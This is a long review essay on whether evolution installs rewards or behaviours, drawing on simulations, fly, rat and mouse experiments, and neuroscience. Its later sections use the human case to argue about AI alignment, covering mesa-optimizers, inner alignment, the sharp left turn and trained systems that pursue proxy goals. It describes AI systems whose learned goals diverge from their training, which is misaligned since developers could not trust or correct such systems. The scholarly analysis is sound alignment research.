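Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, gave rewards another way to change. Simulated creatures called Ents live for up to 200 seconds in a world with plants to eat. Their reward has weights for food, offspring, pain, and four kinds of item or service that they can collect or exchange. Bailey chose the starting weights by trial and error to produce a lasting population. At the start, an offspring added 1 to the reward, a unit of food or a coin added 0.3, and dying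 early subtracted 1. Only the weight on pain could not change.

An Ent inherits its weights from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward each source will have provided by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its total from each source with that expectation. Suppose it expected 6 units of reward from coins by its current age and received 4. It passes on a slightly lower weight for coins and a slightly lower expectation. If it had received 8, it would have passed on a higher weight and a higher expectation.

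This rule does not depend on whether the coins benefited the mother. It is useful because only Ents that reproduce pass anything on. Those that spend their time on coins eat less and have fewer young, so most of the revised weights come from mothers that collected few coins.

Coins in Bailey's main test were useless, and the supply grew until collecting them left too little time for eating and mating. All 80 populations with fixed reward weights died out, including those that kept learning and those whose bodies could evolve. They died out even though the weights rewarded an offspring more than a coin and penalized early death. Ents could have received more reward under the same weights by collecting fewer coins, but the populations collapsed before they learned to. When mothers revised the weights but bodies could not evolve, 18 of 22 populations survived, and their weight on coins fell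 from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. When bodies could evolve too, nine of 12 populations survived a slower increase in coins, but none of 12 survived a faster one.

Bailey then made the coins directly beneficial or harmful. When they acted as vitamins, supplying energy and making reproduction more likely, the weight on coins rose to the maximum of 1 and the weight on ordinary food fell. When they acted as a mild poison, the weight on coins fell almost to zero and nine of 12 populations survived. None of 12 survived a harsher version of the poison test. In another experiment, Ents that had never encountered coins began with a weight of almost zero on them. That weight stayed near zero when the coins were useless but rose to 1 when they were vitamins.

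These changes were due partly to a form of Lamarckian inheritance, which the Baldwin effect excludes. Bailey's mothers altered their offspring's weights in response to their own experience, whereas natural selection works on variation that arises without regard to what would be useful.

The way Ents learn takes the experiment even further from biology. They all share one neural network, which learns from everyone's experience and rewards. An Ent born with a low weight on coins therefore pursues them as much as its neighbors do, until the average weight has fallen far enough to change the network. If Bailey had altered the weights at random instead, selection would have had little effect, because an individual's weights hardly affected its own behavior. The experiment shows that revising rewards can save a population that learning with fixed rewards cannot, but not that mutation and selection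 would have revised them in time.

Bailey also argues that nobody can infer a reward's purpose from the reward alone. If the weight on eating rose to its maximum while all the others fell, the advantage might be that heavy eaters starve out another species competing with them for space, not that food matters most for survival. The liking for pits in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is an actual example. The weight shows that the sight of pits had gone together with reproductive success, but finding out why required checking separately where the food was.

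### Behavior had no chance to evolve

Like other reward-only designs, these studies cannot show that evolution favors rewards over behaviors. A positive weight on food does best among the rewards available, but a newborn that headed for food without learning might have done better. Bailey's newborns had ready-made behavior, but it came from the shared network, not from their genes.

The studies also don't test what happens when evolved rewards are replaced with random ones. In an easy world, the replacement might make little difference. In Kanagawa and Doya's ten trials of the 2024 baseline, no population died out in the first million steps, although all started with weights close to zero. The populations evidently did not need a well-adapted reward to get started.

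An inborn behavior seems more likely to replace fear of predators than any other reward in these simulations. Prey that have to learn to flee may die before they learn, and moving away from a predator helps in every lifetime. A liking for company might last longer, because the nearest group could be anywhere and the animal would have to learn how to join it. Kanagawa and Doya could test this by letting children inherit their parents' starting connections, but nothing the parents had learned. If newborn prey evolved to flee predators with learning switched off, while the reward weight on seeing predators drifted, behavior would have replaced fear, as it replaced the liking for food in Ackley and Littman's long run.

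## What living animals show about inherited behavior and inherited reward

Researchers can test some of these ideas on real animals by breeding fruit flies, which produce a new generation every two weeks in the laboratory. They can control what each generation experiences and which flies leave offspring, but they cannot read a fly's rewards from its genes the way Kanagawa and Doya can with their agents.

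### Breeding flies to learn

Fruit flies feed where they lay their eggs, so a female can taste a fruit before leaving her young on it. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki used this in an experiment published in 2002. They gave flies a choice of orange or pineapple jelly to lay eggs on. One of the two contained bitter quinine for the first three hours, and neither did for the next six. Mery and Kawecki bred the next generation from eggs laid in the last three hours on the jelly that had not been bitter, so flies that remembered which one to avoid had more offspring. They switched which jelly was bitter each generation, so a fixed preference for either fruit was no help in the long run.

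From about generation 15, the flies consistently avoided the jelly that had been bitter. By generation 47, they changed where they laid their eggs after 45 minutes with quinine, while unselected flies needed 135 minutes or more. They also remembered for at least three hours, whereas the unselected flies showed no sign of remembering after two. With enough training both groups did equally well, so selection had improved an existing ability. The selected flies also did better with apple and tomato jelly, which were not used in selection.

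From the first generation on, the flies laid fewer than 2 percent of their eggs on bitter jelly, which contained enough quinine to kill larvae. They did not have to evolve this dislike, so selection improved the learning that went with an inherited evaluation. This is the arrangement the reward claim describes, but the researchers ensured it by choosing a taste that flies already avoided.

Larvae from the populations selected for better learning competed less well with other larvae. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* describes the reverse trade-off, in which flies bred to survive on poor food became worse learners. Selection for learning had no detectable effect in that study. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason fruit flies have not evolved to learn better.

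### When the right choice never changes

The learning claim faces a harder test when the same choice is always right. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, always bred some fly populations from eggs laid on orange jelly and others from eggs laid on pineapple jelly. Half the populations in each group encountered quinine in the wrong jelly before choosing where to lay, so they could learn to avoid it. The other half never encountered quinine, so only an inborn preference could help them.

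After 46 generations, the populations that had been able to learn were better at learning than the others, even though the same choice had been right all along. An earlier model by Daniel Papaj had predicted this. Learning remains useful as long as the inborn preference is too weak, and none of these populations came close to laying all their eggs on the right jelly.

Learning also changed how the inborn preference evolved, but its effect depended on the fruit. When Mery and Kawecki selected for orange, the populations that could learn evolved a weaker inborn preference for it. Learning strengthened the inborn preference when they selected for pineapple. The flies originally laid 42 percent of their eggs on pineapple. At generation 46, the surviving populations that had no opportunity to learn still laid only 41 to 43 percent there, while those that had been able to learn laid 45 to 52 percent,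 even without training.

Real animals can therefore show both effects found in the simulations. Learning hid inborn differences from selection in one case and helped an inborn preference evolve in the other. Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning speeds up evolution when the flies with the best inborn preferences also benefit most from learning, and slows it when the flies with the worst preferences benefit most. They had no data to test this.

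The speeding-up is the less certain of the two effects. An insecticide accident at generation 27 left only four populations in each of the two pineapple groups. Also, the pineapple flies that could learn did learn to avoid pineapple, but they showed no effect several hours after being trained to avoid orange, even though their ancestors had received that training in every generation. Learning could hardly have helped their preference evolve unless it had worked better earlier in the experiment, or in a few flies.

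Instinct had not replaced learning after 47 generations, but that may be too few, since the shift took a long time in Ackley and Littman's simulation.

### Learning some things more easily than others

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats saccharin-flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then made some rats sick with lithium or radiation and shocked the feet of others. When they later tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been sick mainly avoided the taste, and the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that this reversal rules out some simple explanations. For example, if tastes were just easier to learn about, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too.

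The original experiment had no control groups, however, and rats can become wary without learning an association. Domjan and Van Miller found that a shock briefly makes rats avoid unfamiliar lights and noises, and sickness makes them avoid unfamiliar tastes. Miller and Domjan therefore paired a light or a taste with shock or sickness just once, and gave each rat the other punishment a day later. In tests on the sixth day, rats trained with light and shock or with taste and sickness almost completely avoided that light or taste. The other two combinations had no effect.

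Domjan and a colleague found that day-old rat pups show selectivity similar to that of adults, using the feel of a surface instead of a light. Adult rats might have learned from earlier meals that food can make them sick, but day-old pups have had little chance to learn this. The readiness to connect taste with sickness is therefore very probably an inherited learning bias.

A reward signal that indicated only how bad an experience was could not produce this pattern, because it would not show whether the taste or the light was to blame. Arnold and colleagues pair this result with evidence that rats can learn their way around a maze before they find food in it. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, sickness still supplied the evaluation, and the bias determined what the rats connected it with. The maze result is therefore the better counterexample to the reward claim, although curiosity may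 have rewarded the rats for exploring.

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens showed in 2014 that a learning bias can evolve in laboratory flies. Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis news site (UMSL 2014) that earlier explanations of why animals learn some things more easily had been made after the fact. For 40 generations, the researchers paired quinine with a color or an odor and varied how reliable each pairing was. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of inborn predispositions, reports that the flies' learning abilities came to reflect which associations had been reliable. For example, when odor reliably signaled quinine and color did not, flies became better at learning from odor and worse at learning from color. Selection changed which cues the flies learned from without having to give them a new dislike.

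### Mice that dig without being taught

Oldfield mice, which live in the southeastern United States, dig a long entrance tunnel to a nest and a second tunnel that stops just below the surface. If a snake comes in through the entrance, the mouse can break out through the second tunnel. Deer mice, a closely related species, dig short burrows with no escape tunnel. The review *Behavioral genetics and genomics* suggests that the elaborate burrow may be essential to oldfield mice because they live in open country with little cover.

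Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013), in *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, tested captive mice that had never touched sand or had a chance to burrow. Each mouse spent two nights in a large box of packed sand, and each species dug its own kind of burrow. The burrows did not get significantly longer over each mouse's three trials. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and genetics of precocious burrowing behavior in Peromyscus mice*, found that oldfield mice dig burrows at 17 days old, ten days earlier than deer mice.

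This behavior is largely inborn by the measure proposed at the beginning, the share of adult competence that disappears without learning. The measurement is imperfect because oldfield mice dig burrows averaging 181 centimeters in the wild but dug much shorter ones in the laboratory. The size of the box and the short trials may explain the difference, but experience could also contribute.

To find the genes involved, Weber and colleagues crossed the two species and then mated the hybrids with deer mice. About one in eight of the 272 offspring dug an entrance tunnel as long as an oldfield mouse's. This proportion would be expected if a tunnel that long required the oldfield version of three separate stretches of DNA, each with a one in two chance of being inherited. The genetic analysis did find three regions that affected tunnel length, but together they accounted for only about 15 percent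 of the variation in length. A fourth region affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel.

Inborn digging could still depend on an inherited reward if oldfield mice enjoy digging more than deer mice do. Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution*, filmed both species in a transparent tube of sand to compare their digging. Oldfield mice began digging sooner and spent more time on it. A powerful kick with both hind legs made up 30 percent of their digging movements, compared with 3 percent in deer mice.

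Harringmeyer and colleagues then bred deer mice with the oldfield version of one DNA region. Their burrows were over 20 percent longer, and kicks made up a larger share of their digging, but they did not start sooner or dig for longer. This region seems to affect how mice dig rather than how much they want to. Other genes must explain why oldfield mice are keener diggers, and these could act through a reward. Researchers could test for such a reward by seeing whether mice will press a lever to get access to sand.

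### Byrnes's two-part brain

In the essay series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up about 96 percent of the human brain's volume. Genes supply its learning rules and a rough wiring plan, but its output is useless until it has learned from experience. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify its circuits in much more detail, and it produces both inborn reactions and the rewards that train the learning part.

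This resembles Ackley and Littman's design, except that Byrnes puts many instincts in the same part as the rewards. An oldfield mouse's digging is therefore consistent with the hypothesis, but it shows that the 96 percent figure is little evidence for or against the thesis, because a small part of the brain can account for a large share of what an animal does.

The best evidence for a reward signal in mammals comes from neurons that release dopamine. Their activity closely matches a quantity from reinforcement learning called the temporal-difference error,

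$$\delta = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward, and *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s′*) are the animal's learned estimates of future reward before and after something happens. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth a reward of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, the error is 1, and the sound becomes a sign of something good.

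Dopamine activity supports the idea that rewards train the brain, but not Byrnes's division between a learning part and the rest of the brain. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth provide some evidence for that division. They still eat, groom, play and mate, though often less skillfully, so the basic forms of these behaviors cannot depend on anything the cortex has learned. It is harder to establish whether the learning part starts with no useful content. Arnold and colleagues note that rats have circuits dedicated to learning about space. Byrnes can count these as inherited learning machinery, but more specialized machinery leaves less for experience to supply.

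### Turner's argument about the genome

In the essay *Human Values & Biases Are Inaccessible to the Genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly make people value things they have to learn about. A child has to learn the concept of death, for example, and where and how the brain stores it depends on the child's experience. The genome is fixed before any of this happens, so it cannot contain instructions for connecting dread to the right neurons. It can specify responses to things that simple inborn circuits detect, such as sweetness or pain, and learning has to produce the rest. Downing makes a similar point about chess openings.

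Animals' elaborate instincts show only that genes can specify complex behavior. A mouse that has never seen a snake will dig an escape tunnel, but it does not need a concept of snakes or of escape to do so, any more than a bird needs a concept of aerodynamics to fly. The tunnel is therefore not a counterexample to a claim about learned concepts.

Inborn preferences are more of a challenge. Newly hatched chicks that have never seen a hen prefer to approach objects with something like a head and neck. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers, which requires some inborn way of recognizing snakelike things. If inborn detectors can be this specific, genes can shape more of what animals value than a list of tastes and pains suggests. How much more depends on how complex a detector can develop without experience, which Turner's argument does not determine.

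A chick also learns what its own mother looks like and follows her. Its genes contain nothing about her, but they reliably lead it to value her, because a crude detector directs its attention to her while it learns. Byrnes proposes a similar mechanism for human social instincts, in which simple signals from the brain's steering part train the learning part to recognize whatever triggers those signals. So even if Turner is right that genes cannot specify such values directly, they may produce some of them very reliably by indirect means.

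The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raises a different objection in *The Heritability of Human Values* (2022). Twin studies find that genetic differences account for part of the variation in people's political and religious values, which Miller considers hard to reconcile with the view that values come from learning and a few simple rewards. But heritability shows only that genes influence people's values, not how. Genes could affect politics by making some people more anxious or more fond of novelty, without any gene being specific to a political idea.

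### Whether humans have a reward function

De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in humans plays the exact role that reward plays in reinforcement learning, where a single number both trains the agent and defines its goal. Simple inborn signals, such as the pleasure of high-calorie food, are suited to training. But if they were also what we ultimately want, love and science would only be means of getting more of them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that set them off. Acquired goals, such as the well-being of one's children, are more plausible as things we ultimately want, but they have to be learned, and that learning would need its own target.

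De Font-Reaulx therefore separates the two roles. The mind aims at a quantity called basic value, and reward signals are evidence about it, much as the image on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is. This view explains why we can overrule a reward. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without first eating one and regretting it. The view also allows for misleading rewards, as a liking for sugar would mislead a mind whose basic value was healthy eating.

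De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in motivation and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it true. This is the weak point of the account, because a reward signal can be misleading only if there is a fact that it misrepresents. If genes determine that fact, they must do so by some route other than the reward signals, and Turner's argument suggests that would be difficult.

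The separation of roles is convincing even without this account of basic value. It means an inherited reward can steer learning without being what the animal wants. The reward claim, as defined here, requires only that the reward steer learning, so the objection doesn't refute it. But it doesn't follow that an animal's learned values must be a desire for the reward itself.

### Insects and mammals

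Nobody has measured how much of any species' overall behavior depends on learning, so the claim that animals mostly learn their behavior can only be a rough judgment. For mammals, it is reasonable for choices that depend on local conditions, such as what to eat and where to find it, but wrong for burrowing in oldfield mice and probably for many other behaviors that a species needs in much the same form everywhere.

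The claim that evolution mostly installs values rather than behaviors is harder to defend for fruit flies. Three hours of exposure to quinine had no detectable effect on where unselected flies later laid their eggs, and a short life leaves little time to benefit from slow learning. Mammals generally live longer and have parents to look after them while they learn. But insects do learn. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* reports that flies in a greenhouse used learned odors to find food, and honeybees learn the locations of flowers.

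The two groups differ less on the reward claim than on the learning claim. Flies avoid bitter jelly and rats avoid tastes that preceded sickness, and in both cases an inherited evaluation guides what they learn. But the evidence for insects comes mostly from one species. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, also point out that comparisons between species depend on assumptions about past environments that are often impossible to check. A mouse may learn more than a fly because it is a mammal, lives longer, or had ancestors whose surroundings changed in ways that favored learning.

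## The human case as a warning about trained AI goals

Inherited evaluations steer what flies and rats learn, and presumably what humans learn too. But humans can also find out where those evaluations came from, and many who know still choose to have few children or none. Pessimists about AI see this as a warning. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the gene copies that an individual helps its relatives pass on.
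2. Humans do not pursue fitness as such, as their use of contraception shows.
3. So training an AI system for some goal X need not produce a system that wants X.

Humans are enough to show that a selection process can produce minds that do not want what it selected for. Many pessimists expect that trained AI systems will also have goals other than the ones training selected for. A single species is weak evidence for that, so they need to explain why human goals diverged and why the explanation applies to AI.

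### How the argument developed

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the human case much as the thesis that evolution installs rewards does. An animal cannot foresee that eating fat in the fall will help it breed in the spring. Instead, its genes build a brain that finds fatty food rewarding, and the animal learns which prey is tastiest. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding.

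Yudkowsky thinks a creature that wants only fitness is possible in principle. Such a creature would eat because it knew that starving animals don't reproduce. But evolution would have had to rebuild the whole system of motivation around a concept that no human had until recently, whereas attaching planning to the existing rewards was a relatively simple change.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, restated the argument for machine learning. A "base optimizer" is a process that searches for systems that score well on a "base objective". If it finds a system that itself searches through possible plans, that system is a "mesa-optimizer", and the standard it uses to compare plans is its "mesa-objective". In the human case, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective, and the brain is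 the mesa-optimizer. If the mesa-optimizer plans perfectly, then

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\,[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)]$$

Here *θ* is everything that training can adjust, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the resulting policy. Training scores only the policy, so it cannot distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its objective might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors.

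Hubinger and colleagues call evolution only "an evocative analogy" in a footnote, although they add that it is to some extent an existence proof. They put more weight on reasons to expect proxies for the base objective. Proxies save computation, since a child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. They are also easier to specify. Early humans could not have inferred from their senses that DNA exists, so a desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of DNA, whereas pain and food are closely tied to the senses. A process that improves a system in small steps will also probably find proxies first, because caring about the base objective helps only a system that can work out how to promote it.

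Yudkowsky's later statement in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is much more confident. It asserts that even hard training on an exact objective does not create a system that keeps pursuing that objective in new conditions, and cites humans as the only known case. It also notes that effective contraception arrived late in human history, along with many other technologies, so a system's goals might likewise look right for a long time and then fail in several ways at once. Yudkowsky expects abilities to survive such changes better than goals do, because failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that matched the objective during training and departs from it elsewhere.

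Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "sharp left turn" to mean the moment when an AI's abilities start to work far outside its training. *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) compares this moment to human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. Soares notes that people who want more accurate beliefs do not also want to replace their enjoyment of a good meal with calculations about reproduction.

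Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses thought experiments to distinguish caring about children, as most people do, from caring about fitness. Parents would still love children who had somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon. Hardly anyone would agree to die and be replaced by a machine dedicated to spreading their genes, although a true fitness maximizer would accept.

Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares explained it on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* using food instead of sex. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos. Better technology turned a small difference between what humans pursued and what helped them survive into a large one.

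### Testing the premises in simulations

The simulations partly support the second premise. No simulated lineage evolved a concern for fitness itself, and the rewards that did evolve were proxies such as food, movement and the sight of other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, also argue that evolution would almost certainly produce different values if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage. Kanagawa and Doya's results are consistent with this on a very small scale, since prey evolved fear of predators in some runs and attraction to them in others.

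But these agents had no way to represent fitness, so they could not have evolved a concern for it. Bailey's creatures found offspring rewarding only because Bailey built in that reward at the start. The simulated populations therefore resemble Soares's apes, and their lack of concern for fitness shows little about systems that can understand what their training selects for. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, an essay responding to the book, points out that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness, a concept that no genome encodes.

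The optimal-reward experiments are more informative because rewards based on fitness were among the options. Proxies did better than those rewards because the learners had short lives, poor models of the world or limited foresight. The computational reason Hubinger and colleagues give for proxies should therefore weaken as learners become more capable.

This is only partly reassuring. If a proxy no longer has an advantage, training may still not favor the intended goal over it, and a proxy that developed earlier may remain. In Sorg's fishing experiment, for example, the best reward for lives of medium length made fish unpleasant. An agent that kept that reward but lived ten times as long could learn to fish but would have no incentive to.

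In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the predators with the widest mouths inherited a reward that penalized every catch. They are an example of the problem with doors and red things, since selection acted on their behavior rather than on what they found rewarding.

### Two gaps

If evolution installs rewards and people learn their values from those rewards, human values could have diverged from fitness in two ways. The inherited reward may not match fitness, and what a person learns to value may not match the inherited reward. Hubinger and colleagues' terms do not separate these two mismatches, because a human's "mesa-objective" could mean either the reward or the learned values.

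A couple who enjoy sex, use condoms and give no thought to children have learned to value exactly what their inherited reward encourages. The gap is between that reward and fitness. The same gap could appear in Griffioen and colleagues' simulation, whose agents received a reward for mating itself. If those agents had contraception, they could keep mating until their population died out, even though they had learned exactly what the reward encouraged.

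A woman who likes children might decide to have only one because she wants to become a surgeon and give that child a good education. Her decision has at least three possible explanations. Her inherited rewards for status, comfort and affection may outweigh the reward of another baby, which would again be a gap between fitness and reward. Or she may have come to value surgery for its own sake, and would continue even if it brought her no satisfaction or respect. That would be a gap between reward and learned values. There might also be no gap, since parents who raise fewer children with more care sometimes have more grandchildren.

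We cannot tell which explanation is right from the number of children she has. The best test would be to remove the reward that supposedly drives her choice and see whether she still makes it, but this is rarely possible with people. People who deliberately weaken their own drives come closer to such a test. Steven Byrnes gives the example of taking Ozempic to reduce hunger in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Someone who does this is clearly not pursuing what hunger rewards. But they may be pursuing something else they find innately rewarding, such as other people's approval, so even this example is not conclusive.

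The two gaps would call for different remedies in AI. Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the match between the training objective and the developers' goals, and "inner alignment" for the match between that objective and the system's goals. If evolution corresponds to AI training, both human gaps are failures of inner alignment. If evolution instead corresponds to designing a training setup, as Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the gap between fitness and reward is a failure of outer alignment, and a better-chosen reward might have closed it.

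On that second reading, the couple who use condoms are poor evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about training on an exact objective. Human brains received sweetness, pain, affection and sexual pleasure as training signals, not fitness, and the couple learned to want sexual pleasure. Pessimists need examples of systems that fail to want what their own training signal rewards.

Byrnes looks for such examples in a story about "Ev", a fictional designer who wants humans to have high fitness. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and returns in 2025 to find people who eat ice cream, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and care intensely about the position of Jupiter or the details of a tattoo. Byrnes concludes that developers could design all of an AI's drives and still be surprised by what it comes to care about.

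Two of these surprises, ice cream and video games, satisfy old drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did, so they mostly show that the drives were imperfect proxies. The interest in Jupiter is a better example of learned values diverging from innate drives, because no plausible drive refers to planets. These surprises also need not be failures. Byrnes acknowledges that we can give Ev any ultimate goal, and that some goals would leave her quite satisfied with modern humans.

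A gap between reward and learned values can even be useful. Byrnes does not want to take cocaine, although it would presumably be very rewarding. A learner that wanted only reward would want the drug as soon as it heard about it.

We can learn little about this gap from the simulations, because researchers mostly recorded which rewards evolved and how well the agents survived. Bailey's creatures kept collecting useless coins even though collecting fewer would have earned them more reward. This could be an example of the gap, or they may just not have had time to learn. A better test would be to raise agents with an evolved reward for food where all food is beside green rocks, then move the food elsewhere. Agents that kept returning to the rocks long after the food had gone would have learned to value something their reward did not specify.

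### Whether evolution has a target

Kaj Sotala (2023) rejects the first premise in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, arguing that selection favors particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it favors them. In Sotala's example, a breeder who prefers light-colored moths starts with 120 copies of a gene variant for lightness and 80 of one for darkness. The breeder lets all the light moths breed but only some of the others, which gives the light variant a fitness of 45 and the dark variant 32.5. The breeder was selecting for light moths, so it would be odd to call fitness the target. The equations stay the same if birds do the selecting instead.

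In nature, the favored trait also changes. Dark moths did better in England when factories blackened the cities, and light ones recovered when the air became cleaner. In some bacteria, selection alternates between favoring producing a toxin and favoring giving it up. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. When bushes evolve trunks, each gains by shading its neighbors, but once they all have trunks, they all produce less fruit.

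Sotala concludes that we should compare people with the traits selection favored in their ancestors, not with an abstract desire for fitness. Those traits included wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and most people still have all three. In one 2022 study, 22 percent of people neither had children nor wanted any. People also limited family size long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. According to Sotala, humans evolved to weigh children against other things they want, depending on their circumstances, and they still do.

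The best reply comes from leogao, a commenter on Sotala's essay who accepts most of these facts. The breeder chooses a color, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild, the color that spreads is whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce. Reproduction therefore explains both the change to dark moths and the change back, so it is a better candidate than any color for what selection optimizes. More importantly, leogao argues that the warning holds even without one fixed target, as long as selection favored certain drives because of their effects and those drives persist in a world where their effects are different.

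The simulations suggest that the word "target" matters less than either side supposes. Hinton and Nowlan's program had an explicit fitness formula, and Kanagawa and Doya's did not. But the same rewards would have spread in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation whether or not we say it had a target, and none of the agents had access to the rule that decided who reproduced.

Another commenter responded to Sotala's claims about contraception by pointing out that infanticide is a poor substitute, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a great deal of energy. The commenter offered sperm donation as a better example than contraception. Some donors have hundreds of children, and most men know that sperm banks exist, but very few try to donate. Sperm banks could not accept every man, but a population of fitness maximizers would compete for places. Sotala answers that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral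 environment, so selection could not have favored using them. This is correct, but it explains the second premise instead of refuting it. Humans inherited no reward for having offspring they never meet, which makes sperm donation a clear case of the gap between fitness and reward.

In the exchange with leogao, Sotala accepted a weaker form of the warning, that a drive's original function does not control what it does once conditions change. Sotala still rejects the stronger claim that the human case gives us reason to expect an AI's behavior to become almost unrecognizable. How far humans have diverged depends on the comparison. Almost everyone has far fewer children than a man who fathered hundreds, but people still pursue food, sex, company and children, much as their ancestors did.

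The relevant comparison for AI depends on what developers are trying to instill. Sotala thinks training an AI to care about human values is like selecting humans to care about their offspring, which worked fairly well. That seems right for behavior that developers can observe and reward directly, such as refusing to help with a crime. A goal such as "do what is good for people, including in situations nobody has foreseen" is more like fitness, because training can reward only particular signs of it.

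Soares anticipates and accepts the objection that evolution cannot want anything. But an AI might come to see its developers the same way, as too incoherent to have had a clear intention that it could respect.

### From human evolution to AI training

The conclusion about AI depends on how closely training resembles natural selection, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the two differ in important ways. Natural selection has to specify a brain through a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, directly adjusts each of a model's billions of parameters. They think this makes human-like values less likely in AI. With such a small genome, a simple way to produce people who looked like good friends was to produce people who really were good friends. A large model has room for many patterns of friendly conversation without any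 underlying friendliness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another of the book's supplements, they compare such a model to a robot arm, which works without the blood and soft skin of a human arm.

This may be true, but it weakens the human case as evidence. The more human values depend on the genome's small size, the less we can learn from them about a process without that limit. The same applies to one reason Hubinger and colleagues give for expecting proxies, which is that a genome would have had to contain a model of DNA. They themselves note that machine learning seems to differ from evolution here. Modern language models can learn about their developers' intentions from text, but *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* acknowledges that understanding an intention does not guarantee adopting it.

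Reviewers of the 2025 book have also questioned how much follows from the warning even if it is correct. *Lawfare*'s review calls the book's central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, agrees that alien motivations are a real concern but considers them most dangerous in a system that pursues long-term goals and optimizes extremely hard for them. Developers do not have to build systems like that. A model with a slightly wrong idea of helpfulness might give some bad answers, but it could do irreversible harm if it reorganized the world around that idea.

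## The human case as grounds for optimism about trained AI goals

Some optimists agree that humans do not pursue fitness, but think pessimists have compared AI training with the wrong process. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope makes this argument in the most detail in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). He points out that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through the learning process and reward circuitry they are born with. Each person then acquires values from experience. Pope thinks AI training resembles this learning within a lifetime, so the values people learn during their lives are a better guide to AI than human evolution is.

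### Evolution as the designer of a training setup

On this view, selection did roughly what engineers do before training starts, when they choose a network's layout, its learning rule and its reward. A human life corresponds to the training run. Pope argues that a person's inheritance and environment "screen off" evolution's influence on that person's values. In symbols,

$$P(V\mid B,W,E)=P(V\mid B,W)$$

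Once we know the brain a person was born with, including its rewards, and everything they experience, knowing the history of selection that produced that brain does not improve our predictions of what they come to value. If a scientist, rather than evolution, had given a child its liking for sugar, the child would learn to love the same desserts.

The gap between fitness and human values is then largely a gap between a designer's aim and the reward the designer installed, so we can learn little from it about whether an AI will come to value what its own reward encourages.

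Pessimists often treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope objected in 2023 that modern people learn from birth in the modern world, so they and ancestral people are separate training runs with the same setup and different data. The objection is right about someone who grew up with ice cream and contraceptives, but less convincing about the first women to take the contraceptive pill, who had grown up without it. They were more like a trained system that meets something new, although they were still learning.

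Pope also thinks AI training works more like learning within a human lifetime than like evolution, because gradient descent and learning both adjust connections directly, while selection does not. Pope has since argued that a process that can adjust a system directly controls it better than one that can only try variants and keep the best, even if nobody understands how the system works inside. That seems right about behavior, but adjusting connections directly does not let developers adjust values directly. If training scores only what a model does, a model whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things will get the same score if they behave the same way.

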